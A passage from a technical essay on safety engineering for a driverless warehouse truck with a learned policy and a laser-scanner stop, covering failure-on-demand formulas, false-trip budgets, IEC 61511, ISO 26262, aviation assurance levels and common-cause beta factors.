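The number of demands per test is more clearly connected to the risk. A scanner that fails without warning stays failed until a test or a demand reveals the failure. Under the low-demand formula, its average PFD is L × T / 2, where L is the rate of undetected dangerous failures and T is the interval between tests. The formula divides by two because a failure happens, on average, halfway through an interval. *Calculation of PFD using RBD* (Lundteigen and Rausand) describes the average PFD as the mean fraction of a test interval during which the function is down, and notes that it does not depend on the demand rate.

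Suppose L is 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour and T is 1,000 hours. The average PFD is then 10⁻³, which by itself equals the miss probability assumed for the stop. Multiplying it by 5 × 10⁻⁴ demands per hour gives 5 × 10⁻⁷ harmful collisions per hour, which equals the branch's share.

Now suppose the policy makes a dangerous move every 20 hours, or 0.05 per hour. The same multiplication gives 5 × 10⁻⁵ collisions per hour, which is 25 times the rate at which the scanner breaks (2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour). That collision rate is impossible if each breakdown leads to at most one collision before someone repairs the scanner.

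### The harm rate when the scanner breaks

The correct figure comes from asking whether a demand arrives between the breakdown and the next test. If demands arrive at random at a constant rate D, and a time s remains until the test, the probability of at least one demand is 1 − exp(−Ds). The breakdown is equally likely at any point in the interval, so s is equally likely to be anything from 0 to T. Averaging over s and multiplying by the breakdown rate gives

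harm rate = L × [1 − (1 − exp(−DT)) / (DT)].

The derivation assumes that a breakdown within any one interval is unlikely, that the test finds every breakdown, that repair takes no time, and that the first demand after a breakdown causes harm and reveals the failure. When DT is small, the formula reduces to D × L × T / 2, the low-demand result. When DT is large, the harm rate approaches L, because a demand follows almost every breakdown before the next test.

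At 5 × 10⁻⁴ demands per hour, the truck averages half a demand per test interval, and the formula gives 4.3 × 10⁻⁷, slightly below the simple product. At 0.05 demands per hour, it averages 50 demands per interval, and the formula gives about 2 × 10⁻⁶, compared with 5 × 10⁻⁵ from the product.

*Safety Instrumented Systems operated in the Intermediate Demand Mode* (Tveit, 2015), a master's thesis, simulates a single protective channel that fails at random, is tested regularly and takes a short time to repair. It derives the same two limits, D × L × T / 2 and, without repair time, L. Its simulated values between these limits are close to the formula, as the following table shows in multiples of L.

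| Demands per test interval | Simple product | Formula | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.048 | 0.047 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.368 | 0.356 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.801 | 0.789 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.900 | 0.890 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.990 | 0.985 |

The simulated values are a little lower, which makes sense because Tveit's plant cannot have an accident while it is shut down for repairs. They also agree well with an earlier analytical calculation that the thesis reproduces. *An Exact Formula for the Hazardous Event Frequency* (Zimmermann and Hildebrandt, 2024) derives a single closed-form result that covers low, medium and high demand.

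The ceiling at L holds only if the machine stops working until someone has repaired the monitor. Tveit also simulates a plant that keeps running during repairs. Its harm rate rises without limit as the demand rate increases, reaching 51 times L at 1,000 demands per test interval. A warehouse could make a worse mistake by treating the first collision as a driving error and returning the truck to work with a failed scanner. Every dangerous move until the next test would then cause another collision, and the harm rate would return to the simple product, 5 × 10⁻⁵.

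Even with the ceiling, the harm rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ is four times the branch's share. Testing more often lowers the rate, provided that tests are more frequent than demands. If the truck checks its scanner at the start of every eight-hour shift, each interval has an average of only 0.4 demands, and the harm rate falls to 3.5 × 10⁻⁷. Testing every 100 hours would not be enough, because each interval would have an average of five demands and the harm rate would still be 1.6 × 10⁻⁶.

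In the conference paper *Safety Instrumented Systems operated in the Intermediate Demand Mode*, Eisinger, Oliveira, Tveit and colleagues (2015) are sceptical of relying on a single channel at high demand. They argue that a critical application needs redundancy unless engineers can rule out the failure as not credible. If a single channel breaks down, a demand reveals the breakdown only by causing the accident. A second channel can handle the demand, and an operator who checks both channels afterwards can find the broken one.

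Redundancy makes the calculation harder. For a single channel, D × L × T / 2 and L are both upper limits on the harm rate under the assumptions above, so an engineer can safely use the smaller one. For two channels, Eisinger and colleagues found that the standard high-demand formula can underestimate the harm rate when demands are neither rare nor frequent. They recommend a more exact analysis, such as a simulation, for any system in or near that range.

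### Why misjudgements have no ceiling

The ceiling exists because a broken scanner can be repaired. A working scanner can also miss a hazard, for instance when a person's dark clothing reflects too little light. Because this failure is systematic, a later test will find nothing broken, and other people in dark clothing will face the same danger.

If q is the probability that a working scanner misjudges a dangerous move, misjudgements cause harm at a rate of D × q, where D is the demand rate. With 0.05 demands per hour and a q of 10⁻³, that is 5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. This figure is correct for misjudgements, although it was far too high for breakdowns. Only finding and fixing the flaw that causes the misjudgements would lower q, unless the monitor is simple enough to have no such flaw.

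The branch has to cover both causes:

L × [1 − (1 − exp(−DT)) / (DT)] + D × q ≤ share.

For the truck at 5 × 10⁻⁴ demands per hour, breakdowns use 4.3 × 10⁻⁷ of the share, leaving about 7 × 10⁻⁸ for misjudgements. A working scanner may therefore misjudge about one dangerous move in 6,800. If the engineers test the scanner every 500 hours instead of every 1,000, breakdowns use 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ and the scanner may misjudge about one in 1,900.

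The busier policy, at 0.05 demands per hour, is much harder to accommodate. With a test every shift, the risk from scanner breakdowns fits within the share, but the remainder allows a working scanner to misjudge only three dangerous moves in a million. More frequent tests could raise that limit only to ten in a million, even if they eliminated the risk from breakdowns. The engineers need a policy that makes fewer dangerous moves or a monitor that misjudges far fewer of them.

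### False trips as a second budget

A larger protective field reduces misses but causes more false trips, which have their own share of the risk budget, 10⁻⁷ harmful collisions per hour. If one false trip in 100,000 leads to a harmful collision with the truck behind, that share allows 0.01 false trips per hour (10⁻⁷ ÷ 10⁻⁵), or one every 100 hours.

This is a strict limit for a monitor that checks the scene many times a second. One measure in Ferreira and Guérin's survey is the fraction of invalid inputs a monitor rejects when its threshold accepts 95% of valid ones. At ten checks a second, a monitor that rejects 5% of valid inputs would raise 1,800 false alarms an hour. If every false alarm stops the truck, the monitor must reject fewer than three valid inputs in ten million to stay within 0.01 an hour. A high detection rate at the 95% setting is therefore weak evidence of the miss probability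 at a setting the warehouse could use.

The engineers could require three alarms in a row before the truck stops. Waiting for two more checks takes 0.2 seconds, during which a truck moving at 2 metres per second covers 0.4 metres. This increases the stopping distance from 1.6 to 2 metres, the full length of the protective field. Waiting also would not prevent stops caused by a shelf corner that triggers the alarm in every check.

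To find the best setting, the engineers can pool the two shares, for a total of 6 × 10⁻⁷. They then subtract the harm from false trips and divide the remainder by the miss probability. The table shows the results for four invented sizes of protective field, assuming that a test every shift makes the contribution from breakdowns negligible.

| Protective field | Miss probability | False trips per hour | Harm from false trips per hour | Allowed dangerous moves per hour |
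|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2 × 10⁻³ | 0.005 | 0.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Standard | 1 × 10⁻³ | 0.01 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Large | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.03 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Very large | 4 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.06 | 6 × 10⁻⁷ | 0 |

Moving from the standard field to the large one halves the miss probability, but the policy's allowance rises by only a fifth because false trips use much of the pooled budget. The very large field misses the fewest dangerous moves but leaves the policy no allowance.

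False trips can reduce availability as well as harm people. Ferreira and colleagues list high availability among the requirements for a monitor, and a warehouse might reject the large field simply because the truck stops too often to be useful.

The warehouse can also make each false trip less dangerous. If a longer following distance cut the chance of a harmful collision from one in 100,000 false trips to one in 500,000, false trips with the very large field would use 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ of the budget. The policy's allowance would rise from zero to 1.2 × 10⁻³ dangerous moves per hour, the highest of the four settings, but the brakes would also have to meet a stricter requirement.

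## What safety standards let the controller claim

The allowance formula works with any controller failure rate and monitor miss probability that the engineers can justify, but safety standards are more restrictive. IEC 61511, the standard for chemical plants and refineries, caps the reliability that engineers may claim for an ordinary control system. Standards for cars and aircraft instead set levels of rigour for development, and let a team develop one part less strictly if another part backs it up.

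### The floor on the controller's failure rate

IEC 61511 separates a plant's *basic process control system*, which keeps temperatures, pressures and flows where the operators want them, from its *safety instrumented system*, which shuts the plant down when control fails. On the truck, the policy corresponds to the control system and the protective stop to the safety system.

A failed control loop can create a demand on the safety system, for example by closing a valve that should have stayed open. Under clause 8.2.2, engineers may not assume that such failures happen less often than 10⁻⁵ times per hour, or about once in 11 years, for any one hazard. The official guidelines, IEC 61511-2 (2003), explain that any lower rate would fall within the hourly SIL bands, so the team would be claiming a safety system's reliability for equipment that did not meet the requirements for one. The guidelines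 also point out that a control system with duplicate processors usually has no spares for its sensors and valves, which can also fail.

Ed Marszal, who sits on the American committee that works on the standard, says in a podcast by his consultancy, Kenexis, that engineers complain about this clause more than any other. He thinks the complaint has merit. If every control loop failed once in ten years, a small plant with 100 loops would have nearly one failure a month, and he doubts that plants have close to that many. He still defends the floor because hardware statistics leave out what people do to control loops. Plants often change a loop without the formal review they require for safety equipment, and an operator can switch a loop to manual and leave it there.

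According to Marszal, a team can claim a rate below the floor only if it proves that rate with a detailed analysis. A long record of trouble-free running is not enough by itself. The team may also have to design, operate and test the loop as a safety-critical controller of SIL 1 or higher.

That takes a lot of work for a conventional controller and is much harder for a learned one. Morikawa and Matsubara list four activities in conventional safety development that are hard to apply to learned software: specifying requirements, checking the implementation against them, testing the internal structure, and managing the quality of the development process. They rated four techniques for explaining trained models and judged that none could fully perform any of these activities. They gave a full rating only to their own documented training process, and only for managing development quality. The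 ratings are brief judgements from 2020, but the basic difficulty remains that nobody can trace a policy's behaviour to a written specification. The floor, which is only the default for a conventional controller, is therefore close to permanent in practice for a learned one.

### A factor of ten, claimed once or twice

A control system can also protect against failures, including those that begin elsewhere in the plant. IEC 61511 caps the credit for this too, at a risk reduction factor of 10 for each protective function, which means a claimed miss probability no lower than 0.1.

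In a later Kenexis episode, Marszal gives the example of a fired heater, in which a liquid flows through tubes inside a firebox. If the flow stops, the tubes overheat and can burst. The control system might turn the burner down to a minimum flame when the flow drops, and sound an alarm when the tubes get hot so that an operator steps in. The team may claim both functions, for a combined factor of 100, if the low flow is caused by the failure of a pump outside the control system, but only one if it is caused by a failure of the control system itself. In practice that one would have to be the alarm, because the minimum-flame function normally relies on the flow sensor, whose failure may have caused the low flow.

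The limit is two because the functions share components. Marszal says that fault trees support a factor of 100 when two functions share only the central processor and have separate sensors, input cards, output cards and valves. They do not support a factor of 1,000. Suppose the shared processor is unavailable one time in 1,000. Two functions that each miss one time in ten would together miss about 0.01 of demands, and the processor adds only 0.001. A third function would cut the functions' share to 0.001, but the processor would still add 0.001, so the factor would be about 500 instead of 1,000. A fourth would raise it only to about 900.

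A backup processor does not remove this limit if it takes over only after the main processor detects its own fault, because the main processor may fail without detecting the fault. Marszal therefore rejects vendors' claims that such control systems are redundant.

The same difficulty arises with more reliable safety systems. IEC 61511-2 gives the example of a system with a PFD of 3.05 × 10⁻⁴, which reduces risk by a factor of about 3,300. Multiplying the factors for two such systems gives more than ten million, but the standard rejects that figure because both systems use similar technology, follow the same specification, have the same installers and are exposed to the same weather. It suggests adding a simple relay system instead, with a factor of only 130. The theoretical product is then about 430,000, though the real figure is still likely to be somewhat lower, according to the standard.

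### The truck under both caps

A warehouse truck falls under other standards, such as ISO 3691-4 for driverless industrial trucks, but the IEC 61511 caps are easy to apply to it. With the policy held at 10⁻⁵ dangerous moves per hour and a share of 5 × 10⁻⁷ for its branch, the stop needs a miss probability of

5 × 10⁻⁷ / 10⁻⁵ = 0.05 or better.

The stop has to prevent at least 19 out of every 20 collisions that the policy would otherwise cause, which is a modest SIL 1 requirement. Because of the floor on the rate of dangerous moves the controller can claim, even a policy that had never made a dangerous move would need a stop, whereas without the floor a policy that really made only 5 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous moves per hour would not.

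The second cap limits how much of the protection can come from the control system. Suppose the policy's own computer also runs a routine that slows the truck when a camera detects a person. The routine's credited risk reduction is at most a factor of 10, which leaves 10⁻⁶ harmful collisions per hour. That is twice the branch's share and equal to the target for the whole truck. A second routine on the same computer would add no credit, because the policy started the event. The rest of the reduction has to come from equipment outside the control system, in this case the scanner and its separate circuit.

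The floor does not constrain the truck as designed. The policy's allowance of 5 × 10⁻⁴ is 50 times above the floor, and the stop's miss probability of 10⁻³ is 50 times better than necessary. The floor would matter if the warehouse wanted to use a cheaper stop because the policy was so good.

### Decomposition in ISO 26262

Under ISO 26262, car makers divide the rigour of development between parts. A team first assigns each safety requirement an *automotive safety integrity level* (ASIL) from A to D, where D is the strictest. QM, for quality management, is below A and means ordinary good practice with no special safety measures. If two sufficiently independent elements can each satisfy the requirement, the team may give them lower levels than the original. The standard calls this *decomposition* and permits only certain pairs of levels.

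| Original level | Permitted pairs |
|---|---|
| D | C and A, B and B, or D and QM |
| C | B and A, or C and QM |
| B | A and A, or B and QM |
| A | A and QM |

If QM counts as 0 and A to D count as 1 to 4, each pair adds up to the original level. The sum is only a memory aid, since nobody has shown that the work for two level-B elements prevents as many failures as the work for one level-D element. IEC 61508 is stricter. It lets a team claim one level more for two independent elements of equal rigour than for either alone, but the team may not repeat the step to reach a higher level.

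For learned components, the pair of interest is D and QM, which puts the whole requirement on the monitor and none on the controller. Morikawa and Matsubara recommend this arrangement for learned software. Under ISO 26262, when one element performs the intended function and the other is its safety mechanism, the mechanism should take the higher level. This suits a learned controller because the monitor is normally smaller and simpler.

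Each element has to satisfy the original requirement by itself. The truck's scanner can satisfy it for collisions with people in its protective field, but not for a pallet that slides off in a fast turn. If the truck were a road vehicle, its designers could not rate the policy QM for the pallet hazard until they had added something like the speed interlock.

The team also has to look for *dependent failures*, in which one cause defeats both elements or a fault in one spreads to the other, and control every plausible cause it finds. Possible causes include a shared power supply, a shared sensor and a mistake in a shared requirement. If the truck's policy steered by the same laser scanner that triggers the stop, dirt on the scanner's window could make both fail, and the team would have to control that risk before claiming the lower level for the policy.

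Morikawa and Matsubara also propose a design without a separate monitor. ISO 26262 generally treats combinations of three or more independent hardware faults as safe because they are so unlikely. They suggest extending this rule to three or more learned components that either take different inputs or have different models, training data and development teams. They acknowledge that the standard gives no failure rate for the rule. The extension looks weak to me, because the fact that separate chips wear out independently gives little reason to expect three networks to err independently on the same foggy scene.

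### Why decomposition leaves the hardware targets alone

Decomposition relaxes the measures against systematic failures but not the targets for random hardware failures, which stay at the original level. The target rate for random hardware failures that violate the safety requirement is below 10⁻⁸ per hour for ASIL D and below 10⁻⁷ per hour for ASIL B.

Suppose a team splits a level-D requirement between two level-B elements and calculates that hardware failures will defeat both together at a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. That rate meets the level-B target but is five times the level-D target, which is the one that applies. The calculation already accounts for the redundancy, because it includes only failures that defeat both elements. If the team also used the looser level-B target, it would count the same redundancy twice.

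The limit on how often a working policy makes a dangerous move still has to come from the allowance formula, because none of these hardware figures sets one and the QM label has no failure rate attached.

### Assurance levels and run-time assurance in aviation

Civil aviation has a comparable scheme in ARP4754B, the guideline for developing aircraft systems, and its companion on safety assessment, ARP4761A. Development assurance levels run from A, for errors that could cause a catastrophe, down to E, for errors with no effect on safety. A part that could cause a catastrophic failure alone has to meet level A. If the failure would take errors in both of two independent parts, the team can develop one to level A and the other to at least level C, or both to level B. For a hazardous failure, which is one step less severe, the team can use level B with at least level D, or level C for both. A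 part needs a higher level than these if its errors alone could cause a failure severe enough to require it.

In aviation, a level-A monitor therefore greatly reduces the assurance required of the controller in a catastrophic pair, but the controller still needs at least level C. ISO 26262 would accept QM for the corresponding controller.

Level C suits neural networks poorly. DO-178C, the guideline for airborne software, requires tests at this level to execute every statement in the program. A typical network executes nearly all of its statements when it processes one camera image, so a single test could come close to full coverage while providing almost no evidence about the trained parameters. In a conventional program, the same coverage would at least exercise most of the separate rules.

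ASTM F3269, a standard practice for run-time assurance, bases the safety argument on the components around a complex function, which may be a learned one. These components are an input check, a monitor and a recovery function, all of which the applicant can assure by conventional means. The complex function therefore does not have to meet the assurance level that its task would otherwise require. F3269 does not set a fixed failure rate that the applicant can claim for the complex function, so the applicant still has to work out how often the recovery function will have to take over.

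Littlewood and Rushby (2012) point out in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* that guidance for commercial aircraft, like that for small drones, recommends a simple channel that monitors a complex one and triggers recovery.

### Claim limits in British nuclear practice

IEC 61511 limits what a team can claim for the controller, and Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation also limits what a team can claim for the protection behind it. Its *Safety Assessment Principles* advises that a claim about common-cause failure in a redundant system should in general be no better than one failure in 100,000 demands, or 10⁻⁵. The regulator judges this to be the best figure that current data and methods can support for a simple system. A complex or novel system may be limited to 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻³.

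The protection system of the Sizewell B reactor shows roughly what reliability can be claimed for complex software. It has two parts, either of which can shut the reactor down. According to Littlewood and Rushby, the primary part contained about 100,000 lines of code, partly because it tests its own hardware and manages its own redundancy. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much software was free of faults, so the requirement was a probability of failure on demand (PFD) no worse than 10⁻³. The secondary part is much simpler and does not depend on software.

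On the truck, a limit on how low a miss probability can be claimed for the monitor also limits how often the policy may make a dangerous move. Suppose the warehouse installs a second scanner and each has a miss probability of 10⁻³. Multiplying the two gives 10⁻⁶, which would allow the policy 0.5 dangerous moves per hour. If no better than 10⁻⁵ can be claimed for the pair, the allowance is 0.05 per hour, or one dangerous move every 20 hours, and adding more scanners does not raise it. At a limit of 10⁻⁴ the allowance is one every 200 hours, and at 10⁻³ it is one every 2,000 hours, the same as with a single scanner.

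### What the new documents give learned components

The documents committees and regulators have written for learned components mostly add methods to the existing schemes. They do not provide a failure rate that a designer can enter in the fault tree.

The most general is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence: Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions. The truck belongs to the second group. TR 5469 sorts technology into three classes. Engineers can develop Class I technology under existing safety standards. Class II technology does not fully meet those standards, but engineers can identify other methods to compensate. For Class III, no sufficient set of methods is known. A second scale grades how closely the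 AI is involved with the safety function, and its most lenient grade requires that the AI have no influence on that function. The truck's policy probably does not qualify, because it determines how often the stop is needed and how fast the truck is moving when the stop activates.

TR 5469 doesn't give a learned component a number or an integrity level, and it imposes no requirements. Nemko, a certification company, explains that a technical report offers guidance and that the mandatory wording will come in TR 5469's successor, TS 22440. According to the German standards institute DIN, the first part of TS 22440 specifies requirements for the same three uses and is meant to be used alongside existing functional safety standards. An integrity level for the truck's stop would therefore still come from a standard such as IEC 61508. The third part, ISO/IEC TS 22440-3, contains worked examples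 and was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026.

In aviation, the learned component is assigned an assurance level. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has been developing its position on AI in a series of non-binding concept papers. Issue 2, from March 2024, covered systems that assist people or cooperate with them. Proposed Issue 03 (EASA, 2026), released in June 2026 and open for comment until 12 August, adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate with no human present. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, an unsigned 2026 blog post about the proposal's opening chapters, reports that each AI system's level depends on the damage its failure could cause.

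The blog post also describes a new form of credit. If an AI system demonstrably makes flying safer overall, EASA could lower its required level by one step, though never for the most catastrophic failures and never below a set minimum. The credit is for preventing accidents elsewhere, so a controller that merely had a very low failure rate of its own would not obviously qualify.

EASA is also writing binding rules. Its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, dates from November 2025 (EASA, 2026). EASA's summary describes it as a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, in response to the European Union's AI Act. According to agency statements in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the framework will at first limit how critical an AI system's function can be and will not permit learning during operation. A second proposal will connect the specifications to existing aviation rules. For now,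 a learned component may receive no credit for the most critical functions because it may not be allowed to perform them.

EASA's approach relies on a declared operational domain, the set of conditions that the system can handle. The blog post calls this a substitute for tracing each output to a written requirement. It works only if the system stays inside the domain. The National Academies warn that a detector for checking whether the system has left the domain will itself make errors if it depends on learned perception. The fault tree needs to include those errors too.

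The industry guideline for aircraft systems that use machine learning is called ARP6983 at SAE International and ED-324 at its European counterpart, EUROCAE. It sets out how to develop and check a learned component within the existing assurance levels. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September of that year. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation from the previous month, gives the joint committee's target publication date as June 2026. The EUROCAE work programme lists a separate report on reinforcement learning, including a gap analysis, with a target of June 2027. A policy like the truck's, if trained by reinforcement learning, would probably have to wait for that report or need a special agreement with the authority.

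### What a fixed cap costs

A cap on the controller's claim is most useful when the controller changes. IEC 61511-2 recommends that plants regularly compare the actual demand rate with the assumed one, because a higher rate may call for a better safety system. A conventional loop may run unchanged for years between reviews, but an update can completely change a learned policy. Morikawa and Matsubara conclude that the whole system needs revalidation after any retraining, because nobody can tell which behaviours the new parameters have altered. If retraining raises the truck's rate of dangerous moves from 10⁻⁷ per hour to 10⁻⁵, a team that had claimed 10⁻⁷ and bought a cheap stop to match would now exceed its share, while a team that had claimed only 10⁻⁵ would still meet it.

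The drawback of the limit is that the team could claim no credit for the better policy while it lasted. At 10⁻⁷ dangerous moves per hour with a stop that misses one in twenty, the truck would cause 5 × 10⁻⁹ harmful collisions per hour, but the team could claim only 5 × 10⁻⁷. The allocation would give the team no reason to reduce the policy's rate of dangerous moves below 10⁻⁵ per hour. A lower rate can be claimed for a conventional controller if it meets the requirements for SIL 1. A learned controller with an equally good record usually can't meet them, so the complaint that the limit is pessimistic is stronger for a learned controller.

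A cap can also be too generous if engineers mistake it for an estimate. Marszal notes that companies commonly enter 0.1 failures per year for every control loop without examining each one. This is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, just above the floor. The habit is tolerable for valves and flow controllers because plants have run great numbers of them for decades, but a new policy has no such history. If the warehouse entered the default figure for a policy that actually made 5 × 10⁻⁴ dangerous moves per hour, and chose a stop that misses one in twenty of them, the branch would contribute 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ harmful collisions per hour, 50 times its share.

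For most machines with a decent monitor, denying the controller credit below 10⁻⁵ seems reasonable. The truck needs a stop that works 19 times out of 20, which is a modest requirement for a laser scanner. Even the sliding pallet can be handled inexpensively, with a speed interlock. Without other protection, a policy capped at 10⁻⁵ for that hazard would exceed the branch's share twentyfold, so the warehouse would have to fit the interlock even if the policy had never taken a corner too fast. The cap is much harder to justify for a car on a motorway, where stopping may itself be dangerous and no simple device can take over. There it could rule out a controller that was safer than any available alternative.

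## Common-cause failures and the beta factor

Two identical scanners on the truck would together miss only one dangerous move in a million if they failed independently. But they would come from the same factory, gather the same dust and probably depend on the same technician for calibration. A *common-cause failure* occurs when one cause makes two or more channels fail so close together in time that none can cover for another.

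Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, trace common-cause failures to a root cause combined with a coupling factor. The *root cause* is the basic reason a component fails, such as a calibration error. The *coupling factor* is whatever exposes other components to the same error, such as one technician calibrating every sensor on a tank. Training the technician reduces the errors, and bringing in a second technician weakens the coupling. Repairing the failed parts may leave both the root cause and the coupling unchanged. At one Norwegian oil and gas installation, six fire dampers on the same air inlet failed to close in tests, for unclear reasons. The same six failed again two years later, and nobody investigated the cause further.

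### Two identical channels

As before, L is the rate at which one scanner breaks down without warning, and T is the interval between the crew's tests, which now cover both scanners. The *beta factor*, β, is the fraction of one scanner's failures that also affect the other. Each scanner therefore has independent failures at a rate of (1 − β)L and shared failures at a rate of βL.

At a time t after the last test, the probability that a particular scanner has failed independently is about (1 − β)Lt. The probability that both have done so is the square of that. Averaging over the interval gives

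(1/T) ∫₀ᵀ [(1 − β)Lt]² dt = [(1 − β)LT]² / 3.

A shared failure has a probability of about βLt by time t, which averages βLT/2. The average PFD for the pair is the sum:

PFD ≈ [(1 − β)LT]² / 3 + βLT / 2.

The first term has a denominator of 3 because both scanners are most likely to be broken late in the interval. Squaring the single-channel average of LT/2 would give a denominator of 4 and make the result too low.

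With the truck's earlier figures, LT is 2 × 10⁻³ and a single scanner has a PFD of 10⁻³.

| Beta factor | PFD of two scanners | Improvement over one scanner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 750 times |
| 1% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 88 times |
| 5% | 5.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 20 times |
| 15% | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 7 times |

With a beta of 5%, the pair's PFD is about 38 times what it would be if failures were independent. The shared term contributes 5 × 10⁻⁵ to the total, and the independent term only 1.2 × 10⁻⁶. The two terms are equal when β is about 2LT/3, here 0.13%, so the PFD roughly doubles if just one failure in 750 is shared.

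More frequent tests help less than they would with independent scanners. Halving T cuts the independent term to a quarter but the shared term only to a half. The crew could also test the scanners alternately, 500 hours apart, and check the other whenever one is broken. A shared failure would then last half as long on average, so the shared term would fall to 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ without any extra scheduled tests.

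### The checklist in IEC 61508

IEC 61508 requires engineers to include common-cause failures in the reliability calculation. Part 6 provides a checklist of about 40 yes-or-no questions for choosing beta. They cover the separation of the channels, differences in their technology, the maturity of the design, the use of failure data, maintenance procedures, staff training and protection from the environment. Each "yes" earns points, and the total determines beta, which lies between 0.5% and 5% for the logic that processes signals, and between 1% and 10% for sensors and for final elements such as valves. Lundteigen explains that Part 6 is guidance, so a team may use another suitable method.

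Hauge and colleagues criticise the checklist for responding too weakly to improvements. A team usually has to change several answers to reach the next value of beta, so physically separating two channels may not lower beta at all. Some questions are also hard to answer during design. An older procedure, Humphreys' method, uses eight factors weighted by expert judgement and allows beta values from 0.01% to 30%.

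For the truck's two scanners, the checklist's beta limits of 1% and 10% give PFDs of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ and 1.0 × 10⁻⁴. Most of the second scanner's benefit therefore depends on the checklist score.

### Field data from six Norwegian installations

To replace some of this judgement with data, Hauge and colleagues at the research institute SINTEF reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations, covering three to four years of operation at each. They went through the records with plant staff in meetings of three to five days. They counted a common-cause event when similar components failed from the same cause and the failures were found in the same test or at about the same time. The table covers dangerous failures that the equipment's own diagnostics had not detected.

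| Equipment | Undetected dangerous failures | Of these, in common-cause events | Suggested beta | Beta in 2013 handbook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown valves | 279 | 68 | 12% | 5% |
| Blowdown valves | 73 | 17 | 12% | 5% |
| Fire dampers | 44 | 23 | 20% | 5% |
| Pressure safety valves | 148 | 32 | 11% | 5% |
| Gas detectors | 74 | 20 | 15% | 7% |
| Fire detectors | 65 | 19 | 15% | 7% |
| Process transmitters | 112 | 32 | 15% | 6% |

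Every suggested value is at least twice the earlier handbook value and exceeds the checklist's maximum of 10%. The truck's pair of scanners would have a PFD three times as high at 15% as at 5%.

The suggested values still involve a good deal of judgement, as the level transmitters show. Of their 54 failures, 41 were single and 13 occurred in three common-cause events, which affected nine, two and two transmitters. Dividing 13 by 54 gives a beta of 24%. Counting each event as a double failure, whatever its size, gives 6 out of 47, or 13%. A third estimate takes account of how many components could have failed together. If each group has n components and Y of them fail in an event, then

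β = Σ Y(Y − 1) / [(n − 1) Σ Y],

where the sums include the single failures. The records do not identify the groups, so Hauge and colleagues assume nine transmitters in each, the size of the largest event. This gives 76/432, or 18%. They finally suggest 15% for all process transmitters.

The counting rule probably makes the estimates too high for a redundant pair, because it includes valves that failed together but belonged to different safety functions and so were not backups for each other. But the study may have missed shared causes that took longer than one test interval to make a second component fail. Differences between sites matter at least as much. Estimates for shutdown valves ranged from 5% at one installation to 40% at another, so even a good industry average could be badly wrong for a particular plant. *Reliability Data for Safety Equipment* (Ottermo, Hauge and Håbrekke, 2021)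 has since updated the handbook's beta values using much more operating experience.

### American reactor data and models for more than two channels

In the beta-factor model, a shared failure disables every channel in the group, so a third scanner on the truck would lower the PFD only from 5.1 × 10⁻⁵ to 5.0 × 10⁻⁵. In practice, a shared cause may disable two scanners and leave the third working.

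The *multiple Greek letter model* allows for this by adding more conditional probabilities. Beta is the probability that a channel's failure also affects at least one other channel. Gamma is the probability that a failure affecting at least two channels affects at least three, and delta is the probability that a failure affecting at least three affects at least four.

The *alpha-factor model* starts from counts of events instead of failed components. In a group of m channels, with n_k events in which exactly k channels failed,

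α_k = n_k / (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_m).

If two of 100 failure events disable both channels of a pair and the other 98 disable one, α₂ is 0.02. Those two events account for four of the 102 component failures, so beta is about 4%. Treating α₂ as beta would therefore understate beta by about half. Idaho National Laboratory's *CCF Parameter Estimates* gives results in both alpha factors and Greek letters.

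The laboratory compiles these figures for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission from failure reports at commercial reactors. *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022) uses reports from 2006 to 2020. A common-cause event must involve two or more components in the same system at the same plant that failed or deteriorated from a shared cause. The failures must occur close enough together in time to threaten the system's task, and must not result from equipment outside the component's defined boundary. Partial failures receive fractional weight.

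Ma and Kvarfordt combine the counts for each type of equipment with a general starting estimate, based on data from 1997 to 2015. For a pair of components, that estimate has an α₂ of 0.02, half the value from the 1991 to 2005 data. For motor-driven pumps failing to start, the data include four common-cause events and about 340 independent failures, which gives an α₂ of 0.011 with a 90% interval from 0.0017 to 0.026. The highest α₂ is 0.153, for extreme environmental conditions clogging the moving screens that filter debris from cooling water.

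The general estimate for pairs corresponds to a beta of about 4%, well below the Norwegian values. The American rule excludes failures in different systems and gives partial failures less weight, so the gap is not evidence that reactors are three or four times better protected.

For three channels, the general estimates are 0.0144 for α₂ and 0.00468 for α₃. These correspond to a beta of 4.2% and a gamma of 0.33, so about a third of shared failures disable all three channels. If the truck's scanners followed this pattern, adding a third scanner would reduce the PFD from about 4.1 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.4 × 10⁻⁵. That is a useful gain, but far smaller than it would be if the scanners failed independently.

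*Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes separate alpha factors for different causes of failure. Starting estimates for environmental causes are two to three times the general ones, while those for faults inside a component are about half the general ones. A scanner's failure therefore makes its neighbour's failure more likely if the cause is dust than if it is a worn-out motor.

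The same paper reports a growing shortage of data. Reactors averaged 32.8 common-cause events a year from 1997 to 2001 but only 3.3 from 2017 to 2020. This decline is good for safety but makes the estimates harder to update.

### Why beta does not fit a controller and its monitor

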